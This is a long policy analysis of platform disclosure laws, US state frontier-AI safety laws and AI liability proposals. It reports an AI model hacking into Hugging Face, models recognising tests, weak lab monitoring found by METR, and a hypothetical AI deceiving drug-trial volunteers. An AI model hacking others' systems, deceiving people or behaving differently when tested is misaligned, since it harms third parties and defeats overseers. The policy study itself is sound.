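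X sued, arguing that the state wanted to pressure platforms into removing lawful speech. A trial judge applied the *Zauderer* test and let the law stand, but the Ninth Circuit reversed in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). It held that the reports on these categories were not commercial speech because they did more than tell customers the terms of a service. Deciding whether a post counts as racism or disinformation means taking a position on a political dispute, and California was making companies state their positions. The court therefore applied strict scrutiny and found that the state had less intrusive ways to inform consumers, such as asking whether a platform moderates a certain kind of speech without making the platform define it.

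California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce those provisions. Platforms must still publish their terms of service and describe to the state how they enforce them, including how automated systems enforce the terms and how staff respond to users' complaints. These disclosures therefore cover a platform's procedures but not how much hate speech it found.

The other defeat involved a law more like the DSA, California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, also from 2022. It required companies to assess how each online feature that children were likely to use might harm them, including by exposing them to harmful content. Companies had to plan how to reduce those risks before launching the feature, and give the assessment to the attorney general on request. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged the law.

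In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked the assessment requirement. It reasoned that the state was making companies act as its censors by requiring them to form opinions about which content might harm children and then act on those opinions. Keeping the assessments confidential did not change the result, because companies still had to write down their opinions for the government. The court lifted an earlier block on other provisions, including limits on collecting children's data and on manipulative design, because the trial judge had not analysed them separately. In March 2025 that judge blocked the entire Act again, and California appealed.

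By this reasoning, an American copy of the DSA's risk assessment would probably fail. The DSA asks companies for their views on civic discourse, elections and mental health, and then requires them to address the risks. European regulators value these open-ended questions because they can cover unforeseen harms, but the Ninth Circuit objected to this kind of question.

### Writing a disclosure law that survives

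The Ninth Circuit left a way forward. In the design code case it said that California could have required disclosure about data practices and product design without asking whether children would see harmful content. A state could follow that suggestion by asking for facts that a company can count:

- how many minutes users under 18 spend on the app between midnight and 6am;
- how many notifications it sends them during school hours;
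- how many of them dismiss a time limit when it appears.

A company can report these figures without saying what it thinks of any post. The European risk reports lack figures of this kind. An American law that required only such measurements would cover fewer harms than the DSA, but parents and researchers could learn more from it about addictive design.

US courts can block disclosure rules that require only factual figures. A 2024 California law on addictive feeds would have required platforms to publish how many minors used them and how many had a parent's consent for certain features. A federal judge blocked that provision in December 2024, seeing no reason why publishing the totals would reduce children's use of social media or the harm it does. The state had not explained who would act on the figures.

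The burden matters too. In 2022 the federal appeals court covering Florida blocked a requirement that platforms give users a thorough explanation every time they removed a post, with fines of up to $100,000 for each failure. A platform that removes millions of posts could not do this without great expense, and might have stopped moderating to avoid it. The same court let Florida require platforms to publish their general rules. Another appeals court upheld both kinds of disclosure in Texas. The Supreme Court set aside both judgments in *Moody v. NetChoice* for other reasons, so it has not settled how the *Zauderer* test applies to platforms. (The same uncertainty affects disclosure laws for AI developers.)

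A careful legislature would therefore keep each disclosure requirement separate, so that a court could strike down one and leave the rest in force, and would not attach any duty to suppress lawful posts. It would also gather evidence on how people would use each figure. For instance, a state could use figures on night-time minutes to check whether limits like those in Meta's settlement are working, and parents could use them to compare Instagram with TikTok if both companies had to count minutes the same way.

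## Disclosure laws for frontier AI developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed disclosure laws for frontier developers, and the EU's AI Act imposes similar duties. These laws require companies to report on their own tests and safeguards, not on their users' posts, so they are less exposed to the First Amendment objections that defeated California's social media rules. They also require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Six months later an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, and the state said the incident was not serious enough to trigger the law's reporting rule.

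### The stricter bill that California's governor vetoed

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before training such a model, a developer had to write a safety protocol, secure the model against theft and make sure it could shut the model down completely. The bill barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. It also required yearly outside audits and created a state board to oversee frontier models. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation.

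OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Critics said it would hold developers responsible for what other people did with their models, discourage companies from publishing model weights, and let one state regulate a national industry. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that eight of California's members of Congress also intervened, which was unusual for a state bill. Anthropic, after winning amendments, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that it singled out expensive models regardless of how people used them, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous.

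Newsom then convened a group of experts, and Senator Scott Wiener based SB 53 on their recommendations (Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The new bill left out the ban on dangerous releases, the mandatory audits and the board (Stanford Law School, *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis*, 2026). It also had no shutdown requirement. Industry lobbying weakened it further before it passed (Winshell, *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, 2025). Newsom signed it in September 2025. He had said it "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025).

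SB 53 also allows smaller fines. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, down from $100 million in SB 1047.

### What the laws require

The three state laws share most of their wording. Each defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm to which a model contributes by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control.

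| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main threshold** | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same | Over 10²⁵ operations, any revenue |
| **What developers publish** | Safety framework, and a risk summary with each new model | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries where needed; fuller documents go to the regulator |
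| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| **Whistleblower protection** | For staff who manage serious risks | No section on it | For staff who manage serious risks | Through the EU's general whistleblower law |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
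| **Start** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits in 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models. Internal use matters because a developer may use a powerful model for months before selling it.

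New York's law used to be stricter. Alex Bores's bill, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul objected that it would impose "broad compliance obligations" and wasn't specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had agreed on changes with the legislature, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the law close to California's. They removed the release ban and reduced the maximum fines, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. But New York also added an office within its financial regulator, and large developers must pay for that office.

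Illinois followed in July 2026. Its lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). A developer is unlikely to build a separate model for each state, so the laws will probably affect what it does nationwide. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that Michigan and Massachusetts have similar bills.

The EU has more power over what developers do. Under the AI Act, the developer of a model above the threshold must test it, reduce its risks and keep it secure. The European Commission can also evaluate the model and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Signatories agree to send the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, and not to go ahead with a model whose risks they have judged unacceptable. Meta refused to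 sign, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must show another way that they comply with the Act. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on sale before August 2025 into compliance.

### Turning a safety framework into an enforceable promise

Before these laws, a developer that ignored its own safety framework mainly risked embarrassment. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025) gives the text that changed this in California. The process works as follows:

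1. The developer writes a framework covering ten topics, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies and how it protects the model's weights.
2. It publishes the framework. With each new model, it also publishes a summary of the risk assessments it carried out under the framework, the results, and how far outsiders took part.
3. It must comply with the framework, and must not make false or misleading statements about whether it has done so.
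4. If it breaks these rules, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

The state therefore only has to compare what the developer did with what it said it would do, and doesn't need to know how to test whether a model could help someone make a virus. This is a central part of Bores's case for such laws. Companies know their own best practices better than regulators do, but they have broken voluntary commitments and undercut one another on safety, so the state has to enforce the plans they write. In the two-firm example, a developer that had promised six months of testing would be penalized for stopping at three, which would give its rival more reason to trust the promise.

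But the developer also decides what to promise. None of the three states sets a maximum level of danger or a minimum period of testing. A state can fine a developer that promises 60 days of testing and stops after 40, but a violation is much harder to prove if the developer promised only "appropriate" testing. Enforcement could therefore lead developers to write vaguer frameworks. New York may be better able to prevent this, because its developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, whereas California's need only describe how they approach it, though Morrison Foerster's comparison treats the two requirements as identical. New York's regulator can also demand additional information through new rules, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* points out.

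A developer can also change its promise. In California, it has 30 days to publish a material change and a justification. It doesn't need the state's approval, and the law's text doesn't require it to publish the change before releasing a model.

Making frameworks enforceable does little to stop developers from weakening their commitments. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause less than two months after SB 53 made frameworks enforceable, and it published the new policy and its reasons, as the law requires. OpenAI would also still be following its framework if it relaxed its safeguards under the clause about less careful rivals. California could enforce that clause's conditions, such as the public announcement, but not the safeguards OpenAI had given up.

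The law can stop a developer from secretly breaking a specific promise, but it can't stop developers from openly lowering their standards together. It is still useful when a release is close and managers are tempted to skip a test, because the developer would have to explain why it changed its policy.

SB 53's fines are too small to add much pressure. The smallest company covered by the main duties takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. If releasing a model a month early were worth $50 million, a $1 million fine would offset only 2% of the gain, even if it were certain. The attorney general would have to prove 50 separate violations to offset all of it, and SB 53 does not say whether ten skipped tests count as ten violations or one. The EU's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of $10 billion is $300 million.

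### The first year in California

The Hugging Face breach in July 2026 exposed a gap in the reporting rule. According to Pho, the state said that the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold. The law recognises only four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gets at a model's weights without permission, and death or injury follows;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury follows;
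- a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

If a model breaks into another company's systems without hurting anyone or doing enormous damage, the incident could fit only the last category, and only if the model also deceived its developer. The law therefore does not cover most near misses, which could warn regulators before anyone dies. New York and Illinois copied the four categories, so their 72-hour deadlines would not have helped. The EU's Code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if no one was injured. It is less clear how far the Code applies to unreleased models.

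California still had other powers. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the breach in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state can use a subpoena to obtain facts that a developer had no duty to report, but only after it learns there is something to investigate.

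A second dispute is closer to the law's purpose. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including on the danger of losing control of a model. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, says OpenAI released its Astra models without publishing the assessments (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the accusation is right, OpenAI may have broken SB 53, which requires developers to comply with their own frameworks. OpenAI's written commitment gave the Midas Project something definite to check. But only the attorney general can seek fines, so the group can't sue, and California does not appear to have fined anyone under the law so far.

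In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A stricter law would also bind OpenAI's rivals, but OpenAI's model had just attacked another business, so the company had good reason to ask for one even if it expected nothing to come of the request.

There is not yet enough evidence to say whether SB 53 has made any model safer. Most large developers had safety frameworks before it took effect. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. They also warn that testing before release has become less reliable, because models more often recognise when they are being tested. A developer could therefore follow its framework exactly, honestly publish reassuring results and still be wrong about how safe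 its model is.

From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report with anonymised, combined details of the incidents it has reviewed. If the threshold excluded the Hugging Face breach, the first report may contain very little. The state's technology department must also advise by the same date whether the law's definitions still cover the right models and companies.

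### What the public versions leave out

SB 53 lets a developer redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. No official routinely checks whether the redactions were necessary.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has seen both what Anthropic published about its models' risks and some of what it withheld. In October 2026 it published its *Review of the “Misalignment in high-stakes settings” section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing unintended aims was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.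 The withheld examples made METR think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested, so someone who read only the public version would have trusted the safeguards too much.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

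That reason has some support in theory, since teams in the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman cut back on safety once they know each other's capabilities. A law that made developers publish their research methods could have the same effect, and would also give those methods to rivals abroad. However, customers and regulators need evidence about weak monitoring to tell a careful developer from a careless one. Publishing that evidence can still be risky, since a description of what a monitor misses would help people evade it.

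One solution is for developers to show the evidence privately to someone who can judge it. SB 53 requires developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but does not require them to use any. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, which neither California nor New York does, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives auditors access to unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. Auditors and developers may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

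These rules would have allowed an auditor to see what Anthropic left out of its public report, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as platforms do under the Digital Services Act. The Illinois auditor also checks only whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following the developer's own framework, so it could approve a developer that faithfully followed a weak one. Even the state gets only a redacted report under the bill, so it has to rely heavily on the auditor's judgment.

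Few people are qualified to do this work, and many of them move between companies and the bodies that oversee them. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how to put SB 53 into practice, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) say California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Since working on the report, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

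Employees can see unredacted evidence every day, so whistleblowers could reveal what developers hide in their public reports. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain staff who report a violation or a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If a worker shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

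But the new protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers falsified test results has to rely on California's older, more general whistleblower law. Late amendments narrowed the group of covered employees, as Winshell (2025) explains in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

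### Too much paperwork, or too little protection?

Opponents of these laws worry that developers will spend their time on documents that make nobody safer, or will move elsewhere. Bores replies that the rules only formalise what responsible companies already do. This is a good answer to the complaint about paperwork, but it also implies that the laws will change little at those companies. Most of the benefit would have to come from improving the practices of less careful developers, or from preventing careful ones from lowering their standards.

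The states have tried to limit the burden. A developer may put its disclosures in the technical report it already publishes with a model. A company that trains a frontier model but has revenue of $500 million or less only has to publish basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, and report critical incidents. SB 53's fines don't apply to it. The revenue threshold protects small companies, but a start-up with billions from investors and little revenue could train one of the world's most capable models without publishing a safety framework.

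Differences between state laws add some compliance cost. In *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the law firm Wiley calls New York's 72-hour rule a marked departure from California's. A developer can handle this by meeting the shorter deadline everywhere. All three states allow their agencies to accept an equivalent federal reporting system, although Congress could instead override the state laws.

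The opposite complaint is that disclosure is too weak. According to Stanford Law School's analysis, SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions", without requiring developers to prove that they can carry them out. Dario Amodei, whose company backed all three state laws, now makes a related argument. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that disclosure had been the right choice when nobody knew what form the risks would take. Detailed rules might have created pointless compliance work while missing the real dangers, he argued, whereas disclosure would produce evidence that lawmakers could use to write narrower rules.

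Amodei now thinks it is "time to go beyond transparency". His main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability showed that frontier models could threaten banks and critical infrastructure. He expects biological risks to follow, and wants governments to have the power to block dangerous models, as aviation regulators can ground unsafe aircraft.

Disclosure was supposed to reveal when stronger rules were needed, so it is odd that Amodei's main evidence is one of Anthropic's own models rather than anything a state collected under a disclosure law. Only a month after his essay, SB 53's reporting rule missed the Hugging Face breach. Singer and colleagues still see the law as a critical first step, because governments that want to approve models or investigate accidents will need the same testing and reporting systems. They also want California to make sure it hears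 about serious incidents.

California may soon go further. Attorney General Bonta and a state senator have introduced a bill to slow AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*. Lawmakers also want to place independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). An auditor who works there every day could see a problem before the developer decides whether to report it.

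## Liability for harm caused by AI systems

SB 53 lets California fine OpenAI for breaking its own safety framework, but it gives Hugging Face no right to compensation for the July 2026 break-in. The CLAIM Act, a draft federal bill that Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released in October, would let outsiders like Hugging Face sue a developer without showing that the developer was careless. The Trump administration also wants developers to pay for the harm their products do, but thinks existing law is enough.

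### What a victim must prove today

Existing law may offer Hugging Face very little recourse. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the main American hacking law requires proof of intent. When an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) chooses its own methods, there may be no human who intended the attack.

A negligence claim doesn't require intent, but it is hard to win for a stranger to the defendant. American courts often refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial losses, and Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in this incident. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a model acts much as a human wrongdoer would.

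A race to the bottom could also lower the standard of reasonable care. If every developer has cut its testing to a month, a month may start to look reasonable. American law partly prevents this. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none either, but the court still found a breach, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. A developer therefore can't defend itself just by pointing to equally careless rivals. But the victim still needs an expert who can say what a better test would have found, and the company holds most of the evidence.

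Product liability is the other possibility. Makers of defective goods can be liable even if they were careful, but courts are unsure whether an AI model is a product, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

A California law, AB 316, stops defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own, though they can still dispute causation and foreseeability, as JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* explains. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks large gaps remain. According to Stanciuc, Weil warns that an AI agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that nobody would be legally responsible.

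### What the CLAIM Act would change

The Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Stanciuc reports that it would also hold developers responsible for harm by their agents even if they had taken reasonable care, a standard known as strict liability. Hugging Face would then have to prove only that OpenAI's agent had caused its loss, and would no longer have to show what OpenAI should have done differently.

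The focus on third parties matters because markets protect them least. Unlike a customer, a company whose servers an AI agent attacks didn't choose the developer and can't protect itself by demanding a better contract or buying from someone else.

Strict liability can also deter releases that negligence would allow. In the earlier example, 5% of careful releases led to an accident that cost 10, so the expected harm was 0.5. Suppose a careful release would earn its developer only 0.4. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing and releases the model. Under strict liability, it expects to lose 0.1, so it waits or makes the model safer. The public gains from this unless the model would have benefited its users enough to justify the risk. For that reason, Choi and colleagues did not want developers to pay for all the harm in every case.

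A narrower bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, so a court would still have to judge how careful the developer was. The bill also provides for criminal liability and covers businesses that operate agents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

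The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, is broader than either. It would declare AI systems to be products and let their victims sue in federal court. A developer would be liable if the victim showed that it had designed the system carelessly, failed to warn of a danger or broken an explicit promise about the system. It would also be liable if the victim showed that the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous, even if the developer had taken "all possible care", according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

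| | Negligence law today | AI LEAD Act | CLAIM Act draft | EU Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can sue** | Anyone owed a duty of care | Individuals, states and the US attorney general | Third parties harmed by an AI agent | Individuals, not companies |
| **Who pays** | Whoever was careless | The developer, and sometimes the deployer | The developer | The manufacturer, or an importer if it is abroad |
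| **Must the victim prove carelessness?** | Yes | Not if the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous | No | No, but the product must be defective |
| **Status** | In force | Introduced in 2025, not passed | Discussion draft | Applies from 9 December 2026 |

Many cases could depend on whether the harm came from a defect or from bad luck. If an agent follows its instructions but damages a stranger's computers in one run out of a million, the developer may argue that no better design exists. The AI LEAD Act would have a jury decide whether the agent was unreasonably dangerous, while Trahan's draft, as its supporters describe it, would make the developer pay for the damage either way.

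The sponsors of the AI LEAD Act want developers to put safety ahead of reaching the market quickly, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. The bill would also apply to harm that happened before it became law, according to the committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. That would help existing victims but would not change past releases.

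Neither proposal is close to becoming law. The AI LEAD Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Trahan published the CLAIM Act as a discussion draft, which invites comments before a formal bill is introduced. Hawley's support for new AI rules puts him at odds with the White House and much of his own party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

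### The chatbot cases

Families have already argued in court that product liability law covers AI systems. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. He had spent months talking to characters on the company's Character.AI app. Garcia argued that the app was a defective product, that the company had failed to warn families of the danger, and that it had been negligent. She also sued the company's founders and Google, which had close ties to the company.

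In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, let most of the case continue. She treated Character.AI as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas that its characters expressed. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words, but Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage that they were speech. Her approach resembles the one that let social media plaintiffs get past Section 230, though a chatbot's maker has a weaker claim to that law's protection because its own system writes the replies.

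Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the terms, so rival developers learned little about what such a death might cost them. The settlements also ended two of the three cases that the law firm Anderson Kill had identified as tests of whether a chatbot is a product.

The third case is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which Matthew and Maria Raine filed in a California state court in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, killed himself. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Their claims include strict product liability, negligence and unfair business practices.

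The Raines' complaint also alleges that OpenAI brought forward the launch of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to beat a Google announcement by one day, and squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. If a jury believed this, the launch date would be evidence of carelessness, and managers at other companies might hesitate to write emails about beating a rival. OpenAI responded in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death and had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use. Whether the law treats AI models as products was still unsettled in July 2026, when the Future of Life Institute was asking legislators to declare that they are.

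After the families sued, OpenAI added parental controls in September 2025, and two months later Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters. Regulators and legislators were also pressing both companies, so the lawsuits may not be the only reason for the changes. But Character.AI gave up a popular feature for all its users under 18, a bigger sacrifice than Snap made when it dropped a filter that few people used.

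### A suit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026 the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced AI models. Claims Journal reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the danger to humanity.

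Those laws suit the plaintiffs' aim because a judge can order a company to stop an unfair practice before anyone is hurt, though the judge can't award damages under them. The main problem with stopping alone is that competitors can use the pause to overtake the company that stopped. An order against all five defendants would prevent them from doing this to each other, but developers outside the case could still overtake them.

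The nonprofits must first show that they are entitled to sue. California requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. The state's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by spending its own resources to counter the practice it is challenging, but not by spending them on the lawsuit. Even if the nonprofits meet the test, a judge may think that legislators should decide whether to halt a whole industry. The companies will also argue that warning about a risk while trying to reduce it is not unfair. The suit was three weeks old in early December, and a court could take many months to settle these preliminary questions.

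### Europe's new product rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make it easier for victims in Europe to seek compensation for some injuries. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not negligence.

The directive also makes it easier for victims to prove their claims. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant documents, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the company then has to disprove it. A developer can also be liable for a flaw that it introduces with an update.

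The directive has large gaps, though. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of personal data files. A European company in Hugging Face's position therefore couldn't use the directive, although a family in the Raines' position could. A manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed that defence. This defence could matter a great deal for frontier developers, who often say they don't fully understand their own models.

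In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses that suffer losses therefore have to rely on national negligence laws, which differ between countries.

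National courts may still be strict. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). Google said that users could check the answers, but the court regarded the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

### Harms larger than the company

Suppose a new model has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $1 billion, but a developer with $100 billion in assets can't pay more than that, so its expected payment is only $100 million. A safeguard that costs $200 million and halves the risk would reduce the expected damage by $500 million. It would save the developer only $50 million, so the developer won't buy it, even under strict liability with perfect courts.

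Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that a larger damages award wouldn't help when a company would already have lost everything. Legislators have three main remedies, each with a different weakness.

#### Compulsory insurance

If the developer had to buy $500 billion of cover before release, a fair premium would be $500 million. An insurer that could see the better safeguard would cut that by about $250 million, so the developer would now spend the $200 million. Insurance also makes the developer pay for the risk earlier, on the day it releases the model, when it is still deciding how much to test, and a careless rival pays more.

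Insuring against harm from AI requires an insurer that can measure the risk and pay the claim. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil says no plausible policy would cover an accident that killed a million people. Insurers are also wary of much smaller losses. Douglas, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, says they can't easily tell which AI failures a court would call foreseeable or who it would decide had caused them. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. A few specialist insurers do cover smaller AI mistakes, such as a chatbot's bad advice, and some test the system first.

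A law requiring insurance that nobody sold would amount to a ban. That may be the right result for a model with a real chance of causing a trillion dollars of damage, but Congress would in effect be letting insurers decide which models to allow.

#### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil wants courts to make AI companies pay for catastrophic risk when a smaller accident reveals it. He imagines an AI system running a trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. The company can afford to compensate them. But the accident also shows that the company released a system that would deceive people to reach its goals, which could have caused much greater harm. The court would therefore award punitive damages on top of compensation, to reflect the risk of catastrophe.

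In the trillion-dollar example, $900 million of expected harm goes unpaid. If 5% of such releases cause a near miss that reaches court, each award has to be $18 billion to make up the difference, which the developer can afford. If only 0.5% do, each award has to be $180 billion. The developer has only $100 billion in assets, so part of the expected harm would again go unpaid. The method therefore works only if at least 0.9% of releases cause a near miss that reaches court.

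It would also reward a company for preventing or hiding small accidents without reducing the large risk. Weil would therefore award these damages only where the cheapest way to prevent the small accident would also have reduced the larger danger. A court would need to understand the system well to apply that test.

American courts normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and they don't base them on harm that never happened. Weil concedes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that legislation is the more likely way to change this. But a statute allowing such awards could be unconstitutional. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If a near miss did $10 million of damage, an $18 billion award would be 1,800 times as much.

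#### A government backstop

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor operators must carry insurance, and all of them contribute if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's policy covers. The Act caps their total liability at the amount the insurance and contributions can provide, now roughly $16 billion, and Congress decides how to meet any further costs.

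Kierans and colleagues think a cap on liability could persuade AI developers to accept demanding safety standards in return, with a federal body certifying that they meet them. The shared pool also gives each developer an interest in its rivals' safety, which it lacks in an ordinary race, because it has to help pay for their accidents.

But a cap on its own would make developers less careful. With a $16 billion cap, the developer's expected payment in the example falls from $100 million to $16 million, and taxpayers or the victims bear the rest. Nuclear operators also need a licence and have federal inspectors on site, so their caution doesn't depend on the threat of damages. Without similar supervision, a backstop for AI would mostly subsidize developers.

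### Cause, blame and delay

Causation can be hard to prove for ordinary harms. Someone who uses a chatbot's advice to build a weapon may also have read textbooks and bought equipment, and the developer will say that the attack would have happened anyway. Strict liability would not remove the need to prove causation. For negligence cases, Ramakrishnan suggests that a malfunction should be enough to get the case to a jury if the model does something that closely resembles a crime, or plainly fails to perform as safely as people are entitled to expect.

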